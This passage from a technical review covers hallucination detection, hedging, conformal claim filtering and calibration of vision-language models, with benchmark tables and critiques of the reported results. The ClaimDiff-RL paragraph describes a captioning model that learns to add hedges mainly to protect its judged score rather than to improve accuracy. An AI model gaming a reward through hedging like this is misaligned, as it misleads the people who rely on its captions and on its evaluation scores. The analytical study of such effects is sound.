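| Epistemic, λ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric, λ = 1 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric, λ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

The drawbacks are larger than they appear from the percentages. With the strongest epistemic penalty, the captions named about 170 fewer hallucinated objects and 670 fewer real ones, or about four real objects lost for each hallucinated one removed. With the strongest aleatoric penalty, the ratio was about twelve to one. The captions also became less similar to human ones, and one about a cutting board covered in food became "a cutting board that has a bunch on it". Running five models also adds computation.

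### Token-Level Confidence

In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023) score captions with only one captioning model, OFA. The simpler version of their method, TLC-A, feeds the model an image and a caption and takes the probability the model assigns to each token. To score a whole caption, it averages these probabilities, leaving out the end-of-caption token because its confidence is often poorly calibrated. To score one word, it uses only that word's tokens.

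The first experiment tested whether the confidence scores can match captions to images on Winoground. This dataset has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The text score is the share of examples in which a model picks the right caption for each image. The image score is the share in which it picks the right image for each caption, and the group score is the share in which it does both.

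| Method | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA's own image-text matching score | 30.75% | 10.25% | 7.25% |
| Best earlier method | 42.50% | 19.75% | 16.00% |
| TLC-A | 29.25% | 27.00% | 17.50% |
| Guessing | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |

Petryk and colleagues report relative improvements of 37% in image score and 9% in group score over the best earlier method. These gains of 7.25 and 1.5 percentage points bring the scores only to about the level of guessing. With 400 examples, an image score of 27% is within one standard error of the 25% expected from guessing. The text score did not improve. One likely reason is that unusual wording lowers a caption's score by about the same amount for either image, so the effect cancels when comparing two images with the same caption but not when comparing two captions.

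The result on SVO-Probes is more convincing. Each of its roughly 6,500 examples has a caption and two images that differ in the action, such as a person swimming and a person walking. Using only the probability of the verb, TLC-A picked the right image 89.47% of the time, compared with 81.23% for OFA's matching score and 50% for guessing.

The second version, TLC-L, trains a small network to predict whether the model's next word matches a human caption. If people continued "a dog" with "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", all three count as right and "standing" counts as wrong. "Resting" also counts as wrong if nobody wrote it, so the training labels have the synonym problem too. Unlike the captioning model, the network also uses the words that come later in the caption.

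To reduce hallucinations, Petryk and colleagues generated 25 candidate captions per image and went through them from most to least probable. They took the first one in which every object word passed a confidence threshold, or the original caption if none did. They chose the threshold so that at least 99% of the objects that passed it on separate images were correct. (Conformal risk control is another way to assess individual words, which Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, combine with uncertainty estimates for a caption-quality score.)

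The next table shows the results on COCO with the largest OFA model. CIDEr measures similarity to human captions.

| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated objects | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.79% | 1.78% | 144.4 |
| Captioning model trained on TLC-L's data | 2.20% | 1.38% | 153.3 |
| TLC-A | 1.81% | 1.24% | 140.7 |
| TLC-L | 1.74% | 1.17% | 141.8 |

TLC-L corrected 252 of the 566 captions that contained a hallucination and introduced one into 38 of the other 19,686. On the test images that earlier papers used, it cut hallucinated objects from 2.0% to 1.4%, the 30% reduction that Petryk and colleagues highlight. For this captioning model, TLC-A did almost as well and needs no extra network. Simply giving the captioning model the extra data removed more than half as many hallucinations as TLC-L did and made the captions more like human ones.

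Learning the confidence estimate helps more when a larger share of the accepted objects must be correct. No threshold on the raw probabilities achieved 99.5% accuracy among the accepted objects, because some hallucinated objects had extremely high probabilities. TLC-L reached that level while still accepting about 60% of the correct objects.

Some corrections made the caption vaguer, replacing "car" with "vehicle" or "apples" with "fruit" where the image did not clearly support the more specific word. Others made it more specific. In one case, the original caption said a giraffe was eating "something", and TLC-L chose one that mentioned a carrot that was not in the image.

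### Long captions from newer models

COCO captions average ten words. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes about 348 words when it describes an image in detail, and the image supports only 78.8% of the model's claims. Token probabilities are less useful in these longer descriptions.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six models describe 5,000 COCO images. The table gives the AUROC for separating hallucinated objects from real ones. "Position" is how many tokens into the caption the object appears. "Attention" is how much the model attends to the image when it writes the word.

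| Model | Token probability | Token entropy | Position | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2% | 73.6% | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.3% | 65.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5% | 68.5% | 73.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.4% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Average of all six | 70.3% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 81.3% |

A word's position in the caption identified wrong words better than either token score on every model, though it uses neither the image nor the meaning of the words. Position also explains much of the success of attention-based scores. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, its attention-based hallucination score fell, but when they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, the score changed little. They attribute 93% of the fall on LLaVA-1.5-13B to position.

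By contrast, the token probability of objects tended to fall or stay the same without the earlier sentences. Earlier text therefore seems to make later words easier to predict whether or not the objects are in the image, much as reasoning raises the probability of the answer that follows it. For example, a description that has mentioned a keyboard and a monitor makes "mouse" likely even if the image shows no mouse.

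*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) found that most object words, real and hallucinated, consist of tokens that hardly depend on the image. In "Nintendo Wii console", the first token, "N", depends on the image, but the tokens that complete the name do not. Their high probabilities are weak evidence that the brand is right. Taking the lowest probability in the name, as TLC-A does for objects, is therefore safer than taking the average.

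Position in the caption is a poor substitute for a confidence score. Chen and colleagues found a prompt for which detectors that rely on position did little better than guessing. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), which looks at unsupported details of all kinds, also found that errors were most common in the middle of long captions, where the text is most specific, and that the last quarter was more generic.

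Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, keep the two sources of evidence apart. One network estimates f, the probability that an object is real, from token confidence and attention. Its training data contain equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects at each position, so it can't use position as a shortcut. A second network estimates g, the probability given only the object's position and how often the caption repeats it. Bayes' rule combines them:

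p(real) = f g / [f g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

If f is 0.3, an object near the start with g = 0.9 has a 79% chance of being real, while a later one with g = 0.6 has a 39% chance. HaloProbe then uses these probabilities to choose among candidate captions in a beam search, a modern version of Xiao and Wang's approach. Zohrabi and colleagues report fewer hallucinations than with methods that alter the model's internal attention, and no loss of fluency.

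Most of these tests count only COCO's object categories, so they miss wrong colours and numbers. Newer datasets cover more kinds of error. *HalLoc* (2025) labels the type of each hallucinated token in 155,000 examples, and *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether a model can mark the exact false words in a long caption.

### Captions that express doubt

A caption can also express doubt in words, for example "possibly a sofa". In the Utrecht University thesis *Using Vision and Language models for Uncertainty-Aware Image Captioning*, Brink (2025) trained BLIP-2 to do this. Brink added hedging words to human captions to match their confidence scores, then fine-tuned the model on the result. A second training stage, which used reinforcement learning, was unstable.

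BLIP-2's use of hedges improved, but the doubt it expressed did not consistently match what human raters expected. LLaVA, a larger general-purpose model, came closer on average, though repeated phrasing may have helped it. The original human captions matched the raters' expectations worst. The confidence scores that BLIP-2 learned from may therefore have been a poor target, since other people did not share that confidence. BLEURT, an automatic measure of caption quality, gave hedged captions lower scores, so training a model to score well on it would discourage hedging even when doubt is justified.

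Hedges inform a reader only if hedged claims are wrong more often than plain ones. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and hedges 20. If 12 of the hedged claims are false, the error rate is 60% with a hedge and 10% without. If the model hedges at random, both rates are about 20%, and the hedges don't help the reader find the false claims. Random hedging still improves the model's score if a judge treats "possibly a dog" as less wrong than "a dog".

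*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows that training can encourage this second kind of hedging. It rewards a model for long captions in which an automatic judge finds few errors. The judge has instructions to count a hedge as an error when the image is clear and to accept it when the image is ambiguous. Even so, hedging phrases made up 1.75% of the words, or seven in a 400-word caption. A further penalty reduced this to 0.89%:

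reward × exp(−0.1 × hedges beyond one per 90 words)

The additional hedges did little to improve accuracy. Captions averaged 1.60 hallucinations without the penalty and 1.52 with it. In a separate comparison with reference captions, however, the hedging model did slightly better, with 0.52 more errors than the reference versus 0.68 for the other model. Both differences are small, which fits the view that the hedges mostly protected the model's score.

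The penalty is crude because it allows the same number of hedges for a sharp photograph as for a blurred one. The printed list of hedging words also includes "around", so "a fence around the house" could be counted as a hedge. A better reward would compare the error rates of hedged and plain claims.

Captions should keep some hedges, especially for readers who can't check the image. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning* (2023) warns that overconfident captions can endanger people with visual impairments, for example when they photograph medication packaging. The caption "the label says 5 mg or 50 mg" gives them a reason to take another photograph, whereas "possibly a box of tablets" leaves out the dose, which they need to know.

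## Conformal claim filtering: limiting false statements in captions

Petryk and colleagues set their threshold for object words on a separate set of images, where at least 99% of the accepted objects were correct. It may do worse on new images, because that accuracy could be partly luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) how to allow for this and guarantee a limit on the average error.

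### From label sets to average error

Split conformal prediction limits how often a set misses the true label, so each image counts as either a hit or a miss. Conformal risk control replaces this with a loss, a number between 0 and some maximum B that measures how bad an output is. The user chooses a limit α for the average loss, and the method picks the least strict threshold λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

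where L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The extra B stands for the new image, whose loss is unknown and which the formula treats as the worst possible case.

Suppose the loss is 1 if a filtered caption still contains a false claim and 0 otherwise. With 99 calibration captions and a limit of 10%, the total loss can be at most 9, because (9 + 1)/100 is 10%. If the loss is instead 1 when a label set misses the true label, the formula gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

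If the new image's loss were known, the proof could choose the threshold on all n + 1 examples so that their average loss was at most α. Because the examples are exchangeable, the new image's expected loss would equal that average. The actual threshold is at least as strict, and the proof assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss stays within α. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on COCO photographs with a limit of 10% on the share of objects missed and measured an average of 9.96%.

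If a stricter threshold can increase the loss, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One remedy is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one.

### Filtering a caption claim by claim

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, used conformal prediction to remove false statements from descriptions. Their method, ConfLVLM, has four steps:

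1. A VLM describes the image.
2. A language model splits the description into short, self-contained claims.
3. A scoring model, such as CLIP, measures how well each claim matches the image, and ConfLVLM drops every claim at or below a threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into a new description.

Here is an invented example with five claims about a photograph of a cyclist in a blue jacket:

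| Claim | Correct? | Score | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is riding a bicycle | Yes | 0.27 | Keep | Keep |
| He is on a city street | Yes | 0.24 | Keep | Drop |
| His jacket is red | No | 0.22 | Keep | Drop |
| A dog is running beside him | No | 0.19 | Drop | Drop |
| The traffic light is green | Yes | 0.18 | Drop | Drop |

The lower threshold removes the claim about the invented dog but keeps the one with the wrong colour. The higher threshold removes both false claims, but also two of the three true ones.

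For this caption, 0.22 is the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. ConfLVLM finds the lowest such threshold for each calibration caption, then uses the ranking rule from split conformal prediction to choose one threshold for all new captions.

A user can also choose to allow small errors. For scene descriptions, Li and colleagues scored each caption by adding 3 points for every wrongly identified object and 1 point for every other error. With a tolerance of 1 point, the cyclist caption would pass at the 0.20 threshold, since only the jacket's colour is wrong.

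If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the false claims left in a new caption stay within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make the filter remove more true claims. As with label sets, the guarantee holds only on average.

The guarantee covers only the list of claims, so the final rewriting step could add errors. Li and colleagues tell the language model not to add claims, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that such rewriting can reintroduce fabrication. Showing the claims as a plain list would avoid this risk.

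### How much the filter removes

For scene descriptions, Li and colleagues randomly split 500 COCO images into 400 for calibration and 100 for testing, and repeated the split 50 times. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and its labels agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 1,182. The table shows results with an allowed error rate of 10% and no tolerance.

| Model | Captions with a false claim, before | after | False claims removed |
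|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% |

The paper's abstract describes the fall from 87.8% as a reduction in the error rate of claims, but the figures are percentages of captions with at least one error. A baseline that removed claims at random suggests that only about a third of LLaVA-1.5's claims were false.

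Most of the claims the filter removed were true. Only 34% of those it removed from LLaVA-1.5's captions were false, which, together with the other reported scores, implies that it removed roughly nine in ten of the true claims. By the same calculation, it removed more than eight in ten of GPT-4o mini's true claims, although only about 5% of that model's claims were false. CLIP's scores separated GPT-4o mini's true and false claims so poorly that the filter did little better than removing claims at random.

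Filtering removed every claim from many captions, including 57% of those from LLaVA-1.5. An empty caption counts as a success because it contains nothing false. If the 57% and the 10.2% describe the same captions, about 24% of the non-empty captions still contained a false claim. The guarantee holds, but a reader who sees only the non-empty captions could easily take it to mean that nine in ten of those are correct.

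Li and colleagues also tested 500 scanned invoices and 500 chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the share of reports within the tolerance again matched the target. For the radiology model MAIRA-2, raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 points cut the share of empty reports by more than half. But a claim that directly contradicts the radiologist's report carries a 3-point penalty, so this setting allows one such contradiction per report.

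The X-ray labels are less reliable than the scene labels because GPT-4o accepted a claim only if the original radiologist's report supported it. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked reports against the images and judged 30 of 97 original reports clinically unacceptable. They also rated 970 generated reports. Their ratings had no positive correlation with CheXbert, an automatic score that compares the findings in a generated report with those in the original, but had a correlation of 0.70 with GREEN, which counts clinically significant errors. The study tested sets of whole reports instead of filtered claims, but ConfLVLM also relies on the original reports. Its guarantee limits errors as the labels define them, so a correct finding that the original radiologist left out counts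 as an error.

### Asking the same model again

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, replace CLIP with scores from the model that wrote the caption. They argue that an outside verifier adds a dependency and makes the system harder to run with limited computing resources. They also reject ordinary token probabilities because these can be high for false claims.

Their first score is the cosine similarity between two averages of the model's hidden states (the vectors that each layer computes for each token), one over the last four layers and one over the eight layers before them. A low similarity should mean that the model's representation of the claim changed late in processing, which earlier work had linked to false output.

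The second score applies self-evaluation to single claims. The model receives the image, a claim and a question about whether the claim is true. The score is the probability it assigns to "yes" relative to "no".

The table compares the scores on the COCO images. AUROC is for separating true claims from false ones.

| Model | AUROC, CLIP | AUROC, hidden states | AUROC, yes or no | Empty captions, CLIP | Empty captions, yes or no |
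|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 63.1% | 55.6% | 81.9% | 57% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52.3% | 57.6% | 76.3% | 65% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 51.9% | 48.8% | 71.6% | 51% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2% | 52.7% | 73.9% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6% | 56.6% | 69.9% | 30% | 0% |

The hidden states were hardly better than guessing, so the main reason to use IntroConformal is the yes-or-no question. For LLaVA-1.5, the question reduced the share of true claims lost from about nine in ten to about two in three. It also produced fewer empty results on invoices. However, on close-up photographs of birds, cars and dogs, it left 78% of LLaVA-1.5's captions empty, compared with 61% for CLIP.

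ConfLVLM limits the share of captions with any false claim, while IntroConformal limits the share of a caption's claims that are false, averaged over captions. The second limit is easier to meet, which could explain some of the fall in empty captions. For LLaVA-1.5, though, 91% of IntroConformal's captions had no false claims, compared with 90% for ConfLVLM, so the easier limit does not explain the improvement for that model.

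A stricter threshold can increase the share of false claims. In the cyclist example, dropping only the true claim about the traffic light raises it from two in five to two in four. IntroConformal therefore can't use the simple formula for conformal risk control. It adds a safety margin to the average measured on the calibration captions:

average false share + √[log(1/δ) / (2n)] ≤ α

where δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. With 400 captions and both α and δ at 10%, the margin is 5.4 points, so the measured average must be at most 4.6%. Trying up to 20,000 thresholds creates more chances for a lucky result. After correcting for this, the guaranteed limit is 17% instead of 10%, with a probability of 90%.

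Atabuzzaman and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that at least 83% of the remaining claims are correct on average. That is too strong, because empty captions count as having no false claims. If 80% of captions were empty and half the claims in each of the others were false, the average share of false claims per caption would be only 10%.

### When a model confirms its own mistake

One objection to IntroConformal is that a model that is confident in a false claim will probably also answer "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. The results partly support this. LLaVA-1.5 gave false claims an average score of 0.66 and Qwen3-VL-8B gave them 0.77, so the models usually leaned towards confirming them. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newer model, also had the lowest AUROC in the table. In a different test, *HalluCXR* (2026) found that five of six leading models invented findings on normal chest X-rays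 while reporting near-perfect confidence.

Such confident errors do not break the guarantee if they are equally common in the calibration captions. They raise the threshold, so the filter removes more true claims. The guarantee can fail if the model makes these errors more often on new images than on the calibration images.

CLIP was a weak verifier for most of these models, so the comparison with it is also not enough to reject outside verifiers in general. A larger VLM from another developer might catch mistakes that the original model repeats, but Atabuzzaman and colleagues did not test one.

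Mistakes in the calibration labels can also affect the filter. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of LLaVA-1.5's labels at random, the error rate stayed below the limit, but 77% of captions were empty. A consistent bias could instead make the threshold too lenient, for example if the labelling model accepts the same false claims as the captioning model.

Another option is to give the model a better view of the image. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) zoom in on parts of the image when a claim's first score is inconclusive, and keep the highest score across the views. In their main experiment, each claim named an object that was either present in the image or absent. When they reused the threshold set on the original scores, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of the data, because zooming also raises the scores of false claims.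 Calibrating on the scores after zooming restores the guarantee.

The filter was also tested on claims from LLaVA-1.5's own captions, of which 20.6% were false. With a guaranteed error rate of at most 10% among the claims it kept, the filter kept 24% of claims without zooming and 34% with zooming. The error rate counts only claims that the user sees, so empty captions can't lower it. With a limit of 5%, neither version could keep any claims.

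Zooming does not help much with claims such as "the cup is left of the plate", because both objects are present in either arrangement. For such claims, Xu and colleagues compared the claim's probability on the original image and on its mirror image, which reverses left and right. This raised AUROC from 57% to 77%.

### Uncertainty in caption scores

The automatic scores that developers use to compare captioning models can also be wrong. CLIPScore, a common one, is a rescaled cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption. It gives a single number, with no indication of how reliable that number is or which word in the caption is wrong.

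Gomes and colleagues (2025) compute CLIPScore many times, randomly hiding parts of the image and some of the caption's words each time. If the score tends to rise when a word is hidden, that word probably doesn't fit the image. For example, if a photograph of a dog on a bench is captioned "a cat on a bench", hiding "cat" should raise the score and hiding "bench" should lower it.

The framework flags words whose average effect passes a threshold. It chooses the threshold to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged words that are correct, averaged over captions. The test captions came from FOIL-it, where each error is a single object word replaced by a similar one. With a limit of 20%, the measured rate was 20.2% for a small CLIP model and 19.8% for a large one. However, the small model found the wrong word in only 40% of the faulty captions and the large one in 51%. A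 specialised method that traces the score back to individual words found it in 84%, but without a guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate.

The same repeated scores give an interval around CLIPScore. Gomes and colleagues fit a bell curve to them, cut off at the limits of the scale. They then use captions with human ratings to adjust the curve's width so that captions with larger errors tend to get wider intervals. They can't aim for intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time, because CLIPScore and the ratings use different scales.

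On VICR, a set of captions with human ratings, this raised the correlation between interval width and error from 0.22 to 0.36 for the small model. The paper reports gains on all four datasets for both models, but the correlation fell slightly for the large model on Flickr8K-Expert, from 0.240 to 0.231. A user can treat a wide interval as a warning but can't attach a probability to it.

### What a 90% average leaves open

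Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore++*, do give intervals a target probability. They train a model on human ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so that it predicts a median rating m and a lower and upper bound, l and u. Calibration then widens the interval:

new lower bound = m − ω(m − l) − β

new upper bound = m + ω(u − m) + β

The same ω and β apply to every caption, and the interval cannot go below 0 or above 1. If the model predicts a median of 0.70 with bounds of 0.60 and 0.80, setting ω to 1.5 and β to 0.02 gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.87.

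The table shows how often the intervals contained the human rating, with a target of 90%. VICR, Polaris and Nebula resemble the training data, while Flickr8K-Expert and Composite do not. The cluster version groups images by similarity, calibrates each of the 63 groups separately and uses the settings that give the widest intervals.

| Version | VICR | Polaris | Nebula | Flickr8K-Expert | Composite |
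|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one calibration | 86.9% | 97.0% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 59.2% |
| Base model, clusters | 90.5% | 97.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 69.9% |
| Large model, clusters | 86.8% | 97.4% | 81.2% | 77.1% | 63.7% |

On the three familiar datasets, coverage ranged from 78.9% to 97.6%. The guarantee holds only on average, so it allows this spread. In the first row, the intervals missed the human rating for 3% of Polaris captions but 21% of Nebula captions. Someone whose captions resemble Nebula's would get coverage well below the 90% target.

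Coverage on Composite, by contrast, is low because its captions are not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

Clustering images by appearance raised coverage on every dataset, mainly by widening the intervals. Coverage on Nebula stayed below 90%, so the clusters missed at least some of the differences that matter. High coverage is also easy to get from uninformative intervals. A simpler version of the model reached 81.0% coverage on Composite, but its intervals spanned about half of the rating scale, and their width was only weakly related to the size of the error.

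Claim filters can have the same uneven coverage. Li and colleagues raise this problem for patient groups, where an average could hide a higher error rate for one group. A hospital could calibrate the filter separately for each group, but it would need enough labelled reports from each.

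## Confidence on degraded, medical and adversarial images

Confidence that is well calibrated on one kind of image can be miscalibrated on another. Images may differ because a user takes photographs in poor light, a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone alters an image on purpose. Accuracy usually drops in such cases, and confidence is a useful warning only if it drops too.

### Damaged photographs

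*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares the stated confidence of two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, with the average probability of their answers' tokens. Ferdous tested the models on 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each, and degraded the photographs in six ways (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution), each at three levels of severity.

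SmolVLM produced a confidence score in only one of 15 trial attempts, so Ferdous used only its token probabilities. Qwen2-VL did produce scores, but their average stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. The table shows how well Qwen2-VL's token probabilities and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
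|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 49% | 92% |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 57% | 96% |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 61% | 92% |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 50% | 95% |
| Strong glare | 87% | 69% | 91% |
| Severe low light | 22% | 68% | 62% |

Ferdous highlights four conditions, including clean photographs, in which the confidence intervals of the two AUROCs do not overlap. But accuracy was 99% in all four, so each comparison depends on a single wrong answer. The intervals also don't overlap for motion blur, moderate low light and very low resolution, and these results are better evidence because they include seven or eight errors each. SmolVLM's token probabilities were less reliable, with an AUROC of 77% on clean photographs.

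In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 points, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 and its token probability by 6. Temperature scaling made this overconfidence worse. The model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the fitted temperature of 0.5 raised its confidence. On the darkest photographs, it raised a stated confidence of 87% to about 98% and the ECE from 65.0% to 75.6%.

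The collapse in accuracy may be partly a scoring error. In a companion study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), the same model scored 60% in severe low light. That study accepts replies that give only the name of a dish, even though the prompt asks for a line starting with "Answer:". If the first study marked such replies wrong, it understated both accuracy and the AUROC of token probabilities.

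The companion study also tests model size and quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. The table gives averages over the clean photographs and all 18 kinds of damage.

| Qwen2-VL version | Accuracy | Replies with stated confidence | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 99% | 56% | 95% |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 64% | 61% | 80% |
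| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 100% | 69% | 98% |

Quantization barely affected the small model's accuracy but made its token probabilities much less informative. The reply format may explain part of this drop. The prompt asked for replies starting with "Answer", so when the model replies with just "beignets", the probability of the first token also reflects uncertainty about whether to start with "Answer".

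Ferdous then chose a token-probability threshold at which each model answered 90% of the clean photographs, and kept it for the damaged ones. Under strong glare, the quantized 2B model answered 65% of the questions and got 18% of those wrong. The 7B model answered 44% under strong glare and 39% in severe low light, all correctly. Ferdous still recommends checking for very dark images before they reach the model, which is sensible because a model with a true error rate of 7% could answer 39 questions without a mistake.

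Larger models can also overstate their confidence on damaged images. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. On 36 easy questions, accuracy fell as the images got worse, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE and refused to answer most often when images were blurred. Refusals did not count towards accuracy or ECE, so refusing a question the model would have got wrong improved its score.

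### Telling a model to abstain

A user can encourage such refusals through the prompt. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) told six models, including GPT-4o mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, to answer "unknown" if they could not classify an image confidently.

In one experiment, the models sorted 1,000 ImageNet photographs into ten everyday classes at increasing levels of noise. Without the instruction to refuse, accuracy fell sharply as noise increased, although the larger models sometimes refused anyway. With the instruction, the models refused to classify more of the noisy photographs and were much more accurate on the rest.

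Another experiment mixed in 1,200 photographs that belonged to none of the ten classes. The largest Qwen2.5-VL rejected 98.6% of them, and 97.6% of all its rejections were correct. Llama 3.2 11B rejected 71.8%. The published version of the study, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), describes robustness on natural images as near-perfect in several settings.

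The instruction was less useful for specialised images. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 electrocardiograms with 500 drawings of random lines. GPT-4o mini rejected all the drawings, but it also rejected about 89% of the real electrocardiograms, which makes it of little practical use for this task. These rejections may still reflect the model's actual limits, because the prompt also allowed "unknown" for a recording that the model could not classify as normal or abnormal.

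The models had the opposite problem on 5,000 galaxy images. Volunteers had already classified the galaxies by shape, so their disagreement showed which images were ambiguous. The models were less accurate on images that volunteers disagreed about more, but they did not abstain on the right images, and the instruction improved accuracy only slightly.

Wang and Nalisnick propose a test to predict whether abstention will work. The model samples 20 captions for an image. A separate text model turns each caption into an embedding, and the score is

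caption diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of captions

If three captions have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their diversity is 0.2. On ordinary photographs, diversity rose with the amount of noise, and the images that models rejected had more diverse captions than those they classified. On images of galaxies, diversity stayed flat as volunteers disagreed more. Flat diversity on images known to be ambiguous is a warning that the model will not abstain when it should.

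The test doesn't need correct answers, but it does need some images known to be ambiguous. With everyday photographs, a user can create these by adding noise. Noisy galaxy images would be a poor substitute for ambiguous ones, because a model might detect the noise and still miss an ambiguous spiral arm. A general caption may also leave out the feature that matters for the classification, but that does not explain the failure on galaxies, because repeated classifications of the same image didn't show the ambiguity either. Caption diversity would need testing in other specialised domains before anyone could rely on it as a predictor.

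### Medical classifiers on images from other sources

*MVC-Bench* (August 2026) tests the calibration of CLIP and related medical models on retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays. The table shows models tuned with CoOp on 16 labelled images per class. "Same source" means the tuning and test images come from the same dataset.

| Model and images | Accuracy, same source | ECE, same source | Accuracy, other sources | ECE, other sources |
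|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 69.2% | 4.4% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 67.5% | 3.9% | 59.5% | 15.1% |
| QuiltNet, tissue | 86.7% | 6.2% | 46.5% | 28.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, X-ray | 73.6% | 7.8% | 74.6% | 9.0% |
| MedCLIP, X-ray | 65.8% | 24.0% | 79.2% | 29.0% |

CoOp stayed much better calibrated on variants of ImageNet. On retinal photographs from other sources, CLIP's accuracy halved and its ECE rose to 33.7%. BioMedCLIP, which was trained on a large collection of biomedical images and texts, lost less accuracy and stayed better calibrated. Medical training alone does not guarantee stable calibration, however. On X-rays, MedCLIP's accuracy rose on the other dataset, but so did its ECE. At 79% accuracy, average confidence can be at most 21 points too high, so some of the 29% ECE must come from underconfidence.

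The calibration method that works best on familiar images may not work best on other datasets. MVC-Bench ranks seven methods by ECE on familiar images and compares this with their ranking on other datasets. Over 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06. A single comparison of only seven methods is weak evidence, but an average this close to zero suggests that the ranking on familiar images doesn't help predict the ranking on other datasets.

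MVC-Bench's training loss adapts the margin term for prompt tuning, using the correct class's average lead over all the other classes. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on familiar images, but in only 4 of 12 on images from other sources. The loss is meant to correct underconfidence, so it can make an overconfident model's calibration worse. For tissue samples, it raised QuiltNet's ECE from 6.2% to 8.6% on familiar images and from 28.2% to 33.6% on images from other sources. Some of its gains are also small compared with the variation between training runs. On retinal photographs, it lowered MedCLIP's ECE by 1.8 points, but the standard deviation across repeated runs without the loss was 2.5 points.

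### Medical questions

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generative VLMs on questions about medical images and measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers. Every model was overconfident. Qwen3-VL-2B was 56.2% accurate but 86.0% confident on average. The 32B version was more accurate (65.1%), but its confidence rose to 95.4%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or changing how the model stated its confidence did not reliably help.

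Platt scaling, a simple correction fitted on labelled examples, worked much better. It replaces a confidence c with

σ(ac + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

For open-ended questions, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence in the 7B and 8B models from 41.9% to 4.2%, but it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change. Like the filters for radiology reports, it needs labelled examples that resemble the images the model will be used on.

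To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a second input, h, which estimates how likely the answer is to be a hallucination:

σ(ac + bh + d)

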